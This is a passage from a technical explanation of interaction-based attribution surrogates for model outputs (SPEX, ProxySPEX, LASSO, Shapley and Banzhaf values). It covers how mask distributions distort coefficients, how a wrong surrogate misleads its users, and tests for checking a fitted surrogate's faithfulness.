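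Butler and colleagues found that boosted trees did much better than the other methods on the hierarchical function but poorly on the function without hierarchy. They show these results only as plots.

When a tree splits on any one feature, the average output is the same in both branches, because every interaction involves four other features that are still random. A split reduces the error only after earlier splits have fixed four members of the same set. With 100 features and splits chosen at random, the probability that four successive splits fix four members of one of the ten sets is about 1 in 78,000.

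SPEX suits this function much better than a tree does, since ten coefficients rarely share a bin and no set exceeds SPEX's limit of five features. On an AND of ten features, SPEX cannot isolate any coefficient, but a tree can follow the hierarchy if the sample includes enough masks that keep all ten features. The two methods rely on different assumptions, so comparing their results can reveal failures that neither would reveal alone.

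### Fitting only small interactions

Regression on all sets of up to d features doesn't use bins that can overflow, and it doesn't require a hierarchy. The effect of leaving out larger sets depends on the distribution of masks.

Under uniform masks, the best surrogate keeps f's own Fourier coefficients on the small sets, as shown earlier with Parseval's identity. Omitting the other terms lowers R², but with unlimited data it does not change the remaining coefficients.

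With a limited sample, the omitted terms act as noise. For 100 features, a regression with a constant, all single features and all pairs has 5,051 coefficients. If interactions among three or more features account for 30 per cent of the variance and the analyst uses 20,000 masks, ordinary least squares adds an error of about 10 per cent of the variance to the 30 per cent already missing. A penalty such as LASSO's can reduce the added error if few of the coefficients are large.

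With a keep-probability p other than one half, the omitted terms also change the coefficients. Let χ₁ and χ₂ be the parities of two features. Their average is μ = 1 − 2p. Writing each as μ + (χ − μ) and multiplying out gives

χ₁χ₂ = −μ² + μχ₁ + μχ₂ + (χ₁ − μ)(χ₂ − μ).

The last product is orthogonal to the constant and to both single features under the new masks. A linear regression therefore discards it and keeps the rest. If the pair has coefficient c and we leave it out, each single-feature coefficient changes by μc. The same expansion for a set of k features gives a change of μ^(k−1)·c for each member:

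| Keep-probability | Leaked from a pair with c = 1 | From a triple | From a set of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.40 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | −0.80 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

At p = 0.9, a function that consists only of the pair's parity appears to have two single-feature effects of −0.8, and the linear fit has an R² of 0.78. These effects correctly describe the average result of masking one feature of a nearly intact input, but it would be wrong to read them as separate contributions that stay the same on other masks.

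Shapley values mix the orders too, because they average over all values of p between 0 and 1. The average of μ^(k−1) is 1/k when k is odd and zero when k is even. This gives the formulas that Butler and colleagues list for converting Fourier coefficients into scores:

Banzhaf value of i = −2·F({i})

Shapley value of i = −2·Σ F(T)/|T|, summing over all sets T of odd size that contain i.

For the parity of three features, each feature has a Banzhaf value of 0 and a Shapley value of −2/3.

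Even with uniform masks, only parity coefficients are guaranteed to stay the same when larger terms are added to the fit. For the earlier function, which equals 4 when the mask keeps both features, the linear fit has an AND coefficient of 2 for each feature. Adding the pair changes these to 0 and gives the pair a coefficient of 4. An analyst who reports AND coefficients should therefore state the size limit.

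### How a wrong surrogate misleads its user

If an explanation omits an interaction, a correction based on it can fail. For example, when a model repeats a false claim that appears in three passages and the explanation lists only one of them, editing that passage does not change the output. Users may also waste effort testing or rewriting words that had no joint effect if the explanation includes an interaction that does not exist.

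False assurance is more dangerous. A hospital might want to know whether a model's recommendation depends on a patient's postcode. If the postcode matters only together with nine other details in the record, masking it changes the output for only one in 512 uniformly random masks. A surrogate can then have an R² above 0.9 without any term for the postcode, as in the earlier example of an AND worth five units. But the patient's actual record contains all ten details, so the postcode decides the recommendation.

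A surrogate can also match the model's output on the intact input perfectly without describing the model well. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that some methods force their scores to add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the intact input and on a reference input. These methods, which include Shapley values, pass any test of that sum by construction.

### Tests for a fitted surrogate

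No one test detects all of these failures, but several are simple to run:

| Test | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| R² on new uniform masks | Missing variance, whatever its cause | ANDs and ORs of many features |
| R² at high and low keep-probabilities | Large ANDs at high values, repeated facts at low values | Rules that need some features present and others absent |
| Removing one or two features from the intact input | Large ANDs behind the current output | Facts with three or more copies |
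| Repeating the fit with more masks | Many small effects | Interactions that the method cannot find with any budget |
| Pairs of masks that differ in one feature | High average degree | Rare rules with little variance |
| Planted interactions | Failure to find known kinds of interaction | Kinds of interaction that the analyst did not plant |

Butler and colleagues measured R² on 1,000 new masks per input. The analyst should compare this value with the ceiling set by noise. Even when R² is high, the explanation may still describe unnatural behaviour if the model was never trained on heavily masked inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore counts an explanation as faithful only if it predicts the effects of changes to the input and the model was trained on such changes or regularised for them.

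An AND of k features has the most variance when half of the masks keep all k, which requires a keep-probability p of 0.5^(1/k). This is 0.87 for five features and 0.93 for ten. An OR of ten copies has the most variance at p = 0.07. Single features have about a quarter of the variance at p = 0.93 that they have at p = 0.5, so the same absolute error gives a lower R². The analyst should therefore report both.

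Removing each of 100 features and each pair in turn takes 5,050 model runs. Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues instead use the surrogate to choose r features whose joint removal should change the output most, then remove them from the intact input and measure the actual change. In Butler and colleagues' experiments, features chosen by ProxySPEX changed the output more than those chosen by LASSO on all four datasets. SPEX beat LASSO only on film reviews, because the budget was too small for SPEX on the other three datasets. A surrogate can do well on this test by finding influential features, even if it predicts the size of their effect badly.

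If R² and the number of terms keep rising as the number of masks grows, the method probably missed many small effects at smaller budgets. If R² levels off well below the noise ceiling, the method probably cannot represent or find the remaining interactions. In Butler and colleagues' experiments, LASSO with single features levelled off like this, while ProxySPEX continued to improve. Recovery can also improve abruptly. In the example with 1,000 equally important sentences, doubling the number of bins raises the number of sentences SPEX recovers from about 70 to nearly all of them.

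**Pairs of masks.** The earlier estimate of the average degree needs a correction if the outputs are noisy. If D is the true average degree and the noise variance is s times the variance of f, the uncorrected estimate is

(D + n·s/2) / (1 + s).

For 100 features, an average degree of 1.5 and noise equal to 10 per cent of the variance, this gives 5.9. Subtracting twice the noise variance from both mean squared differences removes the bias. Ren and colleagues suggest another check that takes little compute. It samples a few masks of each size to see whether the average output rises steadily as the mask keeps more features. This can detect parity-like behaviour but not interactions that cancel when averaged over masks of the same size.

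An analyst can test a method by planting a known interaction in the model's recorded outputs. For example, they can add 0.5 to the output for every mask that keeps five chosen features, then repeat the fit. This shows how strong an interaction has to be for the method to find it against the background of the real model, and it needs no new model runs. The analyst can vary the number of features and plant ANDs, ORs and parities, including non-hierarchical functions like the one Butler and colleagues used. Copying a sentence within the prompt tests for redundancy in the model itself, but it requires new runs. If the model can use either copy, the method should find a negative interaction between them.
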